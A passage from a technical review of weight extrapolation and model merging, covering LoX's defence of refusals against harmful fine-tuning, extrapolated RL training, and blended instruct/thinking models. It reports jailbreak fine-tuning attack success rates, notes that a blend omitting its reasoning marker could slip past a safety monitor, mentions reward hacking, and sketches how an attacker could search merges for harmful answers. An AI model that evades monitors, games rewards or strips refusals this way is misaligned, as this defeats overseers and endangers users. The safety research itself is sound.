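The main experiments use k = 6 and α = 1.25, so the six strongest directions end up at λ = 2.25 while the rest of the update stays at λ = 1. For example, suppose safety training changed a two-by-two matrix by 0.4 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. With k = 1 and the same α, LoX turns those changes into 0.9 and 0.1.

The team chose k by adding only the strongest few directions back to the base model and finding the smallest number that restored its refusals. Six were enough for their main model, a LLaMA-2-7B that they had safety-trained on 65,600 preference examples, and three were enough for the others. The matrices have thousands of directions, and even the top ten made up only about 39% of the update's length on average, so refusal seems to depend on a small part of what safety training changes.

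To test LoX, the team fine-tuned the model with and without it, then measured attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set. GPT-4o mini rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Later fine-tuning data | ASR without LoX | ASR with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
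| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Pure Bad (100 harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |
| Identity Shifting (10 examples of total obedience) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

These are large reductions for a method that needs no training. The model could also still learn from the new data. Accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and helpfulness after fine-tuning on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX.

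LoX's protection has limits. After longer fine-tuning on Dolly at a higher learning rate, the most helpful model with LoX had an attack success rate of 33%, compared with 60% for the most helpful model without it. A competing defense, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, did better than LoX on Dolly, Alpaca and Identity Shifting. It did much worse on Pure Bad, where the attack success rate was 57%, and an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can defeat it by leaving out the safety examples.

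### Where LoX failed

One model, a LLaMA-2-7B safety-trained on 22,500 examples instead of 65,600, became less safe with LoX. Its ASR after the Identity Shifting attack rose from 69.3% to 81.3%. Both figures are averages of three runs, and the results with and without LoX overlap, so the increase may be partly chance. The large improvement in the table above is also uncertain, because the three LoX runs behind the 42.3% average gave 12%, 38% and 77%.

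For a version of Mistral-7B, the team had to cut α from 1.25 to 0.5 because the model wrote nonsense at higher values. LoX also did little for Mistral after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lowering ASR only from 69% to 66%. Anyone applying the method to a new model has to find a suitable α by trial, and the results can be misleading. The next table shows ASR after the Identity Shifting attack on the main model, for different numbers of extended directions. Without extrapolation, ASR was 84.3%.

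| Directions extended | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | Not tested |

With six directions, a step of α = 0.5 made the model more vulnerable than no step at all, but a larger step made it much less vulnerable. A developer who tried α = 0.5 first might reasonably have given up. With 100 directions, α = 1 gave the best result in the table, and ASR was five times as high at α = 1.25. These averages are somewhat noisy, but the three runs with six directions at α = 0.5 gave 98%, 98% and 97%, so at least the increase in vulnerability at that setting looks real.

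Extending the whole update, which is essentially ExPO applied to safety training, made the model's output incoherent at α = 1.25, while extending only six directions by the same amount left its writing normal. At α = 1.5 the six-direction version also became incoherent, and in one example it answered a request for a hit-and-run tutorial with misspelled fragments about an incomplete task. Perin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to noise in the weaker directions.

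This kind of breakdown can make ASR figures misleading. A judge that looks for harmful content will normally rate gibberish as harmless, so a ruined model can have an ASR near zero. The team therefore left out settings they considered broken and also measured helpfulness.

Helpfulness fell before the output broke down. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main model's helpfulness was 2.08 after safety training, 1.79 after LoX and 1.53 after extrapolation of the full update at the same α. At the main LoX setting, the model sometimes answered harmful requests with a single word, such as "No" or "None". Most of the paper's comparisons were made after further fine-tuning, which may restore some of the lost helpfulness. Someone who used the extrapolated model without that fine-tuning would get the less helpful version.

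### Did the model really move to flatter ground?

Perin and colleagues explain LoX by plotting attack success rate (ASR) for weights around the safety-trained model. One axis is the direction in which LoX moves the weights, and the other is the average direction in which later fine-tuning moves them. The safety-trained model lies in a narrow region of low ASR, close to a steep rise, and ordinary fine-tuning is enough to push it out. LoX moves the model into a wider, flatter region where ASR is just as low. The same fine-tuning then moves the weights by a similar amount without reaching the unsafe region.

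The account fits the main results, and it would explain why two models with an ASR of zero can differ so much in how well their refusals last. But the map shows only two directions out of billions, and the team built one of them from the same fine-tunings the map is supposed to explain. The fine-tuned models also do not lie exactly on the map, so the team had to project them onto it.

The table of α values is harder to explain this way. If LoX only moved the model away from the edge of a safe region, a small step should help a little. But with six directions, small steps made the Identity Shifting attack more successful. The safe region may have a more complicated shape than a valley opening onto a plain, or the attack may push the weights in a direction that the map leaves out.

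### Predicting where reinforcement learning would have gone

In 2026, researchers have applied extrapolation to reinforcement learning in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. These runs are expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to stop early and calculate the remaining weight changes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that weights move in roughly straight lines during RLVR training. They fitted a line to each weight's path over time. For more than 70% of the weights, the line accounted for over 0.7 of the variation, while the typical figure for ordinary fine-tuning was around 0.4. Their explanation is that the training signal is very noisy, because a whole answer gets one pass or fail, so most of the updates cancel out over time and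 leave a slow drift in a steady direction.

Because the weights drifted steadily, the team tried to predict later weights from earlier ones. They drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 of a run with a 1.5-billion-weight model and extended it. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose until the line reached about step 900 (λ = 3) and then declined. The team attributes the decline to errors in the estimated slope, since a small error over 300 steps becomes a large one over several thousand.

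Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, try to reduce those errors. They record every checkpoint in the first part of a run, keep only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, and fit a straight line to the movement along it. With 15% to 20% of the training steps, the method matched or nearly matched full 500-step runs for three Qwen models on MATH, a standard set of math problems. It also beat ExPO on all three models with the same compute.

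They then extended the lines to steps 750 and 1,000, past the end of the real runs. The table gives accuracy on MATH for their shortest and longest observation windows.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
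| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

With the 50-step window, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy slipped from 86.2% at step 400 to 84.7% at step 500, a dip that a developer could easily dismiss. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 22.7%, far below its score before any reinforcement learning. A longer window, covering more of the run, fixed the problem for this model but made things worse for Qwen3-4B, which ended at 50.9% with the longer window and 78.3% with the shorter one. Wei and colleagues conclude that the right window has to be found separately for each model, and their data don't show how to predict it.

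More elaborate prediction methods were no safer. On the smallest model, with 75 steps observed, replacing the straight line with a cubic curve gave scores of 66.9% at step 100, 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300. A small neural network did about as well as the straight line. All of these tests were on mathematics, so they don't show how refusals or other behavior changed as scores collapsed.

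### When two training runs differ in only one way

ExPO gained nothing from separately trained models, but researchers at Meta got it to work with a carefully matched pair. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two programming models from the same checkpoint with the same problems and settings, changing only the tests a program had to pass to earn a reward. One model's programs were tested only on small inputs, which slow programs can handle, while the other's also had to pass tests with large inputs, which slow programs fail. The difference between the two models should then mostly reflect how readily each one writes slow code.

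The researchers set the loosely tested model at λ = 0 and the strictly tested one at λ = 1, then built models with λ below 0 and above 1. Past λ = 1, the share of programs that ran out of time or memory fell below the strictly tested model's share. At λ = 2, on problems that both models solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strictly tested model's. The researchers see this as a possible remedy for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. Developers could deliberately train a model to have the bad habit, then extrapolate away from it.

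Wrong answers also increased, first from the loosely tested model to the strictly tested one, and then further beyond λ = 1. The two training runs were designed to isolate the intended change, but the difference between them still included this side effect, and extrapolation amplified it.

In the 32-billion-weight model that used programming tools, the overall share of solved problems stayed almost level from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5. But the models along the line solved different sets of problems, so a steady benchmark score is poor evidence that extrapolation has left a model's behavior unchanged. Over the full range tested, from −2 to 3, 24.4% of the hard problems were solved at every point and 28.5% at none, while the remaining 47.2% were solved by some models but not others. The two models at the extremes shared only a little over half of their solved problems.

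At the extremes the score dropped, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before producing a program the test software could read. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-weight model, where these failures dominated below λ = −1. Performance also degraded earlier for models that reasoned without tools.

### Why the output can break down suddenly

A network applies its layers one after another, so small excesses in each layer can compound. Suppose six layers each multiply a signal by 1, and training raises each multiplier to 1.1. The combined multiplier rises from 1 to about 1.77. Setting λ = 3 triples the change in each layer, so each multiplier becomes 1.3 and the combined multiplier becomes about 4.83. The change in the output is then about five times as large as it was after training, whereas with a single layer it would be three times as large.

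*LARA* (2026) shows the same contrast in a language model. It keeps the model's weights fixed and attaches adapters, small trained modules that add a correction to the signal passing between layers. A coefficient scales the correction, much as λ scales a task vector. At the trained strength, adapters in six layers gave a perplexity of 1.71, better than the 1.96 of a single adapter. At three times that strength, the six-layer version's perplexity was 219, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among 219 equally likely tokens, while the single adapter got worse gradually. Between zero and full strength, both versions changed smoothly from the base model to the adapted one, so tests in that range would not have revealed how differently they behave beyond it.

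Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer of a model, so it is more like the six-adapter case. That may be one reason full task vectors can't be extrapolated as far as a few selected directions, although the noise that Perin and colleagues point to could produce the same pattern.

### Returning to training

The most direct way to stop errors from accumulating is to resume training before they get large. Wang, Liu and colleagues alternate between training and extrapolation. In one schedule, they train for 20 steps, extrapolate the average movement of those steps for another 100, and then train again from the new weights. Each extrapolation takes the latest change to λ = 6, but that change is short, and the next round of training measures the loss at the new weights and starts to correct them. With 180 steps of actual training, this schedule reached 38% accuracy on AIME 2024, which took 1,100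 steps with ordinary training.

A gentler schedule, with 100 steps of each, reached 40% accuracy with 900 real steps, saving a little over a third. Given the same training budget, alternating beat ordinary training on mathematics at all four budgets the team compared. On programming problems, it trailed by about one point at two of the four. Resuming training corrects mistakes that affect the reward, but these runs did not reward the model for refusing harmful requests.

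## Does a blend of two models behave like something in between, and can it do new things?

For benchmark accuracy, a reasonable first guess is that a blend of two models will score between them, closer to whichever parent contributes more. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* describes merging the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its Math and Coder versions, using five methods. On tests of reasoning, science and general knowledge, the merged models mostly scored between their parents. However, TIES, with or without DARE, often produced models that scored below both parents, while SLERP merges beat both on some subtasks. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the merged models scored below both parents.

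Accuracy is only one part of behavior, and other parts change much less evenly along the line between two models.

### Blending a model that answers with a model that thinks

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, blended two official versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version first writes out long reasoning and ends it with a marker. Developers blend such pairs to get most of the accuracy of long reasoning with fewer tokens.

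The team ran three tests. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and each model attempted every problem 64 times. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the table, λ = 0 is the Instruct model and λ = 1 is the Thinking model.

| λ | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens | IFEval replies with the marker |
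|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% | 1,174 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% | 4,933 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% | 6,492 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% | 2,932 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% | 1,445 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% | 1,556 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% | 2,091 | 100% |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, replies to science and IFEval questions get longer, but almost none contain the marker. The share of AIME problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts rises from 77% to 87% by λ = 0.2, while average accuracy rises by less than six points.

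Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from almost absent to almost universal. Average AIME accuracy rises from 55.8% to 71.0%, but the share of problems solved at least once stays at 90%. The model mainly becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

Above λ = 0.6, replies to the mathematics problems keep getting longer, but accuracy stops improving by λ = 0.8. At that point, the blend matches the Thinking model on AIME with 23% fewer tokens.

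AIME accuracy is therefore roughly as expected, but reply length isn't. At λ = 0.5, the average AIME reply is shorter than either parent's. At λ = 0.4, the average IFEval reply is three times as long as the Thinking model's. IFEval accuracy is also lower than both parents' at all three blends from λ = 0.2 to 0.5.

### A monologue with no end marker

Wu and colleagues say that the blends below λ = 0.4 answer without explicit reasoning, but they measured only whether the closing marker appeared. One of their examples, from the blend at λ = 0.4, suggests that a model can reason at length and leave the marker out. In it, the models are asked whether they consider themselves smart and told to reply with one of three set phrases. The Instruct model gives only a phrase. The Thinking model writes a monologue, the closing marker and the phrase. The blend writes much the same monologue, then a wrong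 marker that normally begins a call to an external tool, and then the phrase.

This could explain much of the drop on IFEval. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer. But the Thinking model also writes long monologues and scores 86.6%, so the scoring software presumably discards everything before the marker. If the marker is missing, the monologue counts as part of the answer and breaks the length limit. Sampling settings are an unlikely cause, because accuracy stayed between 69.7% and 71.3% across the twelve combinations the team tried with this blend.

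The blend seems to have inherited thinking aloud but not marking where the thinking ends. An application that normally hides the thinking might therefore show all of it to the user, and a safety monitor that looks for reasoning before the marker might find none. Neither parent in the example thinks aloud without the marker, so a developer who tested only the parents could easily miss the problem.

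### Where the switch happens

Blends of different model pairs switch to marked reasoning at different values of λ. Wu and colleagues put the switch between 0.5 and 0.8 for a Qwen3 pair with 30 billion weights, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for a pair based on Llama-3.1-8B.

Where the switch happens also depends on the type of question. For the 30-billion-weight pair at λ = 0.6, the marker appeared in 48% of replies on AIME (mathematics), 74% on IFEval (instruction following) and 90% on GPQA-Diamond (science). A developer who located the switch using science questions would misplace it for mathematics, and none of these tests locate it for harmful requests.

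The format of a reply and its accuracy also depend on partly different weights. A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the 4-billion-weight blend at λ = 0.8, leaving all the feed-forward layers out of the blending cut the share of AIME replies with the marker from almost 100% to 0.7%. Leaving out the attention layers instead did not remove the marker, but it lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%.

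Blending only the first 12 of the model's 36 layers produced a model that was less accurate than either parent, at 42.5%, and wrote longer replies than either, averaging 32,151 tokens.

### Can a smooth average hide a jump?

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, describe blends of an instruct model and a reasoning model as a smooth spectrum. They blended the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and also blended a pair of 14-billion-weight models, to produce worked solutions for training smaller models. The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over five difficulty levels. Their λ is 0 at the reasoning model, so the table reverses the scale to put the instruct model at 0.

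| λ | Accuracy, 32B pair | Tokens, 32B pair | Accuracy, 14B pair | Tokens, 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 516 | 81.5% | 532 |
| 0.2 | 85.3% | 575 | 81.2% | 564 |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 612 | 87.1% | 722 |
| 0.6 | 91.5% | 1,192 | 84.5% | 1,281 |
| 0.8 | 92.9% | 2,141 | 90.3% | 1,940 |
| 1 | 90.2% | 3,133 | 91.5% | 2,617 |

Length grows at every step for both pairs. Accuracy is less regular, and for the smaller pair it falls between λ = 0.4 and 0.6. Lan and colleagues attribute such irregularities to small mismatches between the parents, such as different prompt formats.

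Their sample replies seem to change style abruptly rather than gradually. On a problem about doubling bacteria, the versions from λ = 0 to 0.4 write tidy textbook solutions. The version at λ = 0.6 opens with "Okay, let's see" and reasons aloud, as do all versions closer to the reasoning model. This is only one problem, but it shows that you can't tell much about individual replies from their average length. An average of 1,192 tokens could mean that every reply was about that long, or that a quarter were as long as QwQ's and the rest as short as the instruct model's.

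The spacing of the tests also matters. In Wu and colleagues' smaller pair, the marker changed almost entirely between λ = 0.4 and 0.6, which are neighboring rows in Lan and colleagues' table. The two papers therefore don't necessarily disagree, since average length can change gradually while the form of a reply changes over a narrow range. Refusal may be more like the marker than like length, because a model usually either complies with a request or doesn't. But the overall refusal rate could still change gradually if the switch happens at different values of λ for different requests.

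*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides another case where two measures disagree. It tested a blend of Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking at λ = 0.6 on problems chosen because models differ widely in how much they write when solving them.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 13.5% | 11,859 |
| Blend, λ = 0.6 | 20.0% | 12,092 |
| Thinking | 22.0% | 27,238 |

The blend is about three quarters of the way from the Instruct model to the Thinking model in accuracy, but less than 2% of the way in length. The saving in length could be smaller on ordinary questions, since this benchmark favors problems where length varies a lot. Even so, λ clearly didn't predict both accuracy and length.

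### One reason that blending costs accuracy

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier Matters*, looked inside the network for a cause of lost accuracy. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The team calls an activation an outlier if it is more than five times the mean. They found that reasoning models have larger and more extreme outliers than their base models on the same input. If, say, an activation is 60 in the reasoning model and 4 in the base model, and both layers receive the same input, an equal blend gives 32, a value that neither parent's later layers were trained to handle.

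Two experiments with 7-billion-weight models support this account. Shrinking the reasoning model's weights before merging improved the result, as long as the shrinkage was small. Reducing the reasoning model's share did much more damage in layers with many outliers than in layers with few. But the outliers are concentrated near the beginning and end of the network, and those layers might matter for other reasons.

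On six mathematics benchmarks, the base model averaged 29.2%, the reasoning model 58.3% and a plain average of their weights 52.6%. The best existing merging method reached 55.0%, and the best version of the team's method, which adjusts for outliers, reached 57.4%. In a separate comparison, a blend that gave outlier-rich layers more of the reasoning model scored 54.9%, against 53.6% with equal shares and 52.7% with random shares. Outliers therefore seem to explain some of the performance lost by averaging, although the method has several parts and other differences could contribute.

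Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. One DARE merge scored 91.7% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, higher than both of its parents, but 13.3% on AIME 2024, lower than both. It solved 4 of the 30 AIME problems, while the base model solved 5 and the reasoning model solved 13.

### Merged models that beat every parent

The GSM8K score is one of several cases where a merged model did better than all of its parents.

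| Test and merged model | Parents | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DARE merge by Zhu and colleagues | 57.4% and 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Hardest problems in MATH-500, 32B blend at λ = 0.8 by Lan and colleagues | 64.9% and 75.4% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, 30B blend at λ = 0.8 by Wu and colleagues | 90.0% and 96.7% | 100% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. On AIME, the blend solved one more problem than its better parent. In the MATH-500 test, replies were limited to 8,192 tokens. QwQ averaged 5,228 tokens on the hardest problems, so it probably hit that limit on some of them, while the blend averaged 3,763. The blend may have scored higher partly because it finished more of its replies within the limit.

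Lan and colleagues also found that a blend's solutions can be better training data than those of either model it was made from. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 39.2% on seven benchmarks after training on solutions from the blend at λ = 0.2, compared with 37.8% after training on the instruct model's solutions and 32.3% after training on QwQ's.

A merged model may beat its parents for at least three reasons. It may combine skills that the parents have separately, bring out an ability that a parent already had, or be the best of many merges that someone tried. These explanations can overlap, but they have different implications for risk.

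### Combining separate skills

A well-known early example is *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba et al., 2024), which merged a Japanese language model with two mathematics models to make one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. All three had about 7 billion parameters. An evolutionary algorithm generated mixing weights, scored the resulting merges on grade-school problems, and used the scores to generate better mixing weights. After 1,000 trials, the team tested the highest-scoring merge on 250 other problems.

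Song and Zheng report that the merged model achieved top performance on Japanese mathematical reasoning, "a capability present in neither parent model individually". The ability was probably less new than that suggests, because the task requires understanding Japanese, doing the mathematics and answering in Japanese, and the parents already had those skills between them.

To illustrate how far combining skills can go with a made-up example, suppose a model's chance of success on the whole task is its chance of handling the Japanese multiplied by its chance of getting the mathematics right.

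| Model | Handles the Japanese | Gets the mathematics right | Succeeds at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Mathematics model | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Blend | 80% | 65% | 52% |

The blended model's performance falls between its parents' on each skill, but it is more than twice as good as either parent on the task that needs both skills. A developer who tested the skills separately would see nothing unusual.

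Task analogies may work similarly. Ilharco and colleagues also ran the Yelp experiment in reverse, classifying Amazon reviews without using any labeled ones. With a mid-sized text model, accuracy was 90.8% after training on Yelp labels alone, 92.7% with the analogy and 93.2% after training on Amazon labels.

They also used analogies to recognize sketches. To classify sketches of lions, for instance, one can combine task vectors from sketches of dogs, photographs of lions and photographs of dogs. Across sketches and photographs, the analogies raised accuracy over the original model by an average of 3.4 percentage points, about as much as collecting and labeling a hundred examples of the target type. These improvements are useful, but the models could already do these tasks fairly well.

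### Abilities that were already there

The most striking results in Ilharco and colleagues' paper come from an experiment with pictures of kings, queens, men and women. For each category, they fine-tuned image classifiers on the other three and combined the task vectors by analogy. Accuracy on the omitted category rose from 0% to between 30% and 100%, depending on the classifier and the category, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one percentage point.

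The 0% partly results from the setup. The original classifiers' pretraining data included many kings and queens, so the team named the new category "something" to imitate an unfamiliar concept. The merged model mostly gained a link between a new name and images it could already tell apart. The team also compared it with the original classifier, not with the fine-tuned parents. A parent that had learned to call queens "something" might have given some kings the same name.

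Wu and colleagues' AIME results include a similar case. The Instruct model averaged 46.6%, but it solved 77% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. A blend could therefore score much higher without solving any new problems, by finding the right answer more often. When the team replaced the Instruct parent with the Qwen3-4B base model at λ = 0.8, average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once stayed at 93.3%.

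A model can also contain information that its benchmark scores don't reflect. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* evaluates the Qwen2.5 merges both on benchmarks and with simple classifiers trained on the activations of each model's last layer. The classifiers were trained to predict linguistic properties, such as the structure of a word or sentence, across more than 160 tasks. If a classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property.

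The merged models often beat both parents on tests of word structure and sentence structure, even though their benchmark scores mostly fell between those of the parents. Nearly every merging recipe produced this result when the parents were the Instruct and Math versions. Benchmark scores correlated only weakly with scores on the language tests. The strongest correlations, for word and sentence structure, were 0.14 to 0.33.

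A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so these results don't show that the merges had hidden skills. The study also covered only English and one family of models. Still, it gives a reason not to treat an in-between benchmark score as evidence that everything inside the model is in between too.

### Picking the best of many merges

People often try many merges and report the best one, whose advantage may be partly luck. Suppose 1,000 merges all have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors. On a test with 250 problems, the top scorer would be expected to get about 60%. On 1,069 problems, about as many as Akiba and colleagues set aside for their search, it would get about 55%. Real merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so luck raises the top score by less.

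Akiba and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by searching on one set of problems and testing on another. Ilharco and colleagues took a similar precaution when they searched public task vectors. Some of the small gains in the blending experiments are less certain. Wu and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the best ones on the same benchmarks. At λ = 0.8, the smaller blend beat the Thinking model's average accuracy by less than half a point on each of the three benchmarks.

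Testing on separate data removes most of the effect of luck, but selection can also find a merge that is actually better. Such a merge will be good at whatever the search selected for, but the search doesn't control its other behavior.

Search methods have become easier to use since 2024. Song and Zheng list a software library for evolutionary merging and a method called CycleQD, which looks for a set of merges with different skills for AI agents. They also report that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, finds competitive merges with far fewer evaluations.

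### Has a merge produced a dangerous new ability?

These experiments tested mathematics, science, language, instruction following and image recognition. None of them tested for a dangerous ability that all the parents lacked, and none found one.

Combining skills is probably the most plausible way for such an ability to appear. A harmful task might require specialist knowledge from one parent and long, careful reasoning from the other. Both parents could fail a test of the whole task even though their blend passes it, as in the made-up Japanese example. If a parent already has the ability but rarely shows it, a developer has a better chance of finding it before the merge, by giving the parent many attempts at each task.

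Selecting among merges carries a different kind of risk, which depends on what someone is searching for. A developer who picks the most helpful merge would end up with the most dangerous one only by accident. But an attacker could run the same kind of search as Akiba and colleagues with a score that rewards harmful answers, using only the parent models, a set of test questions and enough computing power to score the merges.

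## When does combining several models ruin the result?

Most of the blends described so far had two parents. Developers often merge more than two models, and each extra task vector can interfere with all the others. Sometimes the merged model loses most of an ability that one parent had, even though every parent works well alone. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, call this merging collapse and measure how common it is.

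### Eight specialists in one model

The team used two Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and three sizes of T5, an older Google model. The largest had 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of eight tests in GLUE, a collection of short language problems, then merged each model's eight copies into one. They tried this merge with linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP.

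For each task, they compared the merged model with the copy fine-tuned for that task. Written so that a positive number means a loss, the merging loss is

L = (1 − P_merged / P_specialist) × 100%

where P_merged is the merged model's score on the task and P_specialist is the specialist's. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B after linear averaging.

| Task | Question | Specialist | Merged | Merging loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
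| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 96.0% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.9% | 88.1% | 2.0% |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 86.1% | 82.5% | 4.2% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence support, contradict or leave open another? | 90.8% | 86.1% | 5.1% |
| QNLI | Does this passage answer the question? | 95.3% | 88.3% | 7.4% |
| MRPC | Do these sentences mean the same? | 88.0% | 74.0% | 15.9% |
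| QQP | Are these questions duplicates? | 88.0% | 63.2% | 28.2% |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still hold with its pronoun replaced by a name or noun? | 78.9% | 19.7% | 75.0% |

The average loss is 17.4%, but it is spread unevenly. Five tasks each lost less than 8%, and WNLI accounts for more than half of the total. WNLI has only 71 test questions, but 14 correct answers is too few to attribute to chance, since guessing would get about 35.

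The average loss was at least 13% for every combination of model and method. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller losses. Under linear averaging, the loss rose with size among the Qwen models, from 13.7% to 19.0%, but fell among the T5 models, from 29.0% to 20.0%.

Cao and colleagues also merged adapters for Mistral-7B from a public collection called Lots-of-LoRAs. An adapter is a small set of trained weights that developers can add to a model's own, and each one in this experiment was for a different task. The team drew 25 random groups of eight adapters and merged each group with three of the methods. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original adapters' performance.

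The team concludes that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. The claim about tasks is well supported, since WNLI lost at least 30% in all three Qwen models under every method. The claim about methods is less well supported because it rests on a statistical test that found no significant difference between them, which does not show that they are equal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss was 62.6% with DARE and between 17.0% and 26.1% with the other four methods.

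### Dilution or conflict?

Averaging eight fine-tuned models keeps only an eighth of each task vector. The merged model could do worse on a task because the other seven task vectors interfere, or because too little of that task's own training is left. Merging loss can't separate these explanations because it compares the merged model with the model fine-tuned on that task, not with the model before fine-tuning.

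There is some evidence for dilution. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly merged each of 81 adapters from the same collection with random others. Each adapter was at least 99% accurate on its own task before merging. The adapters best kept their accuracy on tasks that Mistral could already do fairly well before fine-tuning. The researchers also trained a separate adapter to correct each of 639 factual errors made by a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Corrections tended to survive merging when the original model had come close to the right answer. Presumably, a fraction of the task vector is enough when the model needs only a small change.

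But dilution should move a model back toward its original behavior, and it would be odd for a working language model to score 19.7% on yes-or-no questions. Cao and colleagues also saw collapse in some merges of just two specialists, even though an equal average of two still keeps half of each task vector. Both mechanisms probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one does.

### Which conflicts predict collapse?

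TIES discards conflicting changes on the assumption that merges fail because of conflicts between weights. Cao and colleagues tested this assumption on all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists. For each pair, they compared the merging loss with four measures of weight conflict, including how often the two task vectors differ in sign.

They also measured conflict between hidden states, the lists of activations that a layer produces for a given input. They ran every specialist on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and calculated how far apart the hidden states were in the last layer. If two models represent the same input very differently, later calculations that suit one model may not suit a blend of the two.

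Hidden-state distance predicted merging loss better than the four weight measures did. Across five merging methods, none of the weight measures had a statistically significant correlation with merging loss. Their p-values (the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance) ranged from 0.085 to 0.979. For hidden-state distance, the p-values were 0.001 to 0.006 with four of the methods and 0.145 with DARE.

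The contrast is less sharp than these p-values make it look. With 28 pairs, the p-value of 0.001 for hidden-state distance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the p-value of 0.085 for weight conflict corresponds to about 0.33. Hidden-state distance therefore leaves around two thirds of the variation unexplained, and weight conflict could have a weaker effect that 28 pairs are too few to confirm. The pairs also aren't independent, since each specialist appears in seven of them.

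For groups of eight models, the team calculated a difficulty score for each task from the distances between the models' hidden states. They rescaled the distances into similarities, from 1 for the closest pair of models to 0 for the most distant. A task's difficulty is 1 divided by its model's average similarity to the other seven. For WNLI, the average similarity was about 0.20, which gives a score of 4.89. QQP scored 2.51, and the other six tasks scored between 1.47 and 1.78. WNLI and QQP were also the two tasks that linear averaging damaged most.

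The difficulty score predicted losses less well in one of the adapter groups. The task with the highest score, 8.15, lost the most, between 68% and 79% depending on the method, so a developer who screened by score would have caught it. The same screening would have missed two tasks that scored only 1.62 and 1.94 but lost at least 30% under every method. Another task scored higher than both, at 2.78, but never lost more than 17%.

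Cao and colleagues tried using the score to repair a different group. They replaced its hardest task with easier ones, and the worst loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. That's encouraging, but they already knew the task they removed had collapsed, so almost any replacement might have helped.

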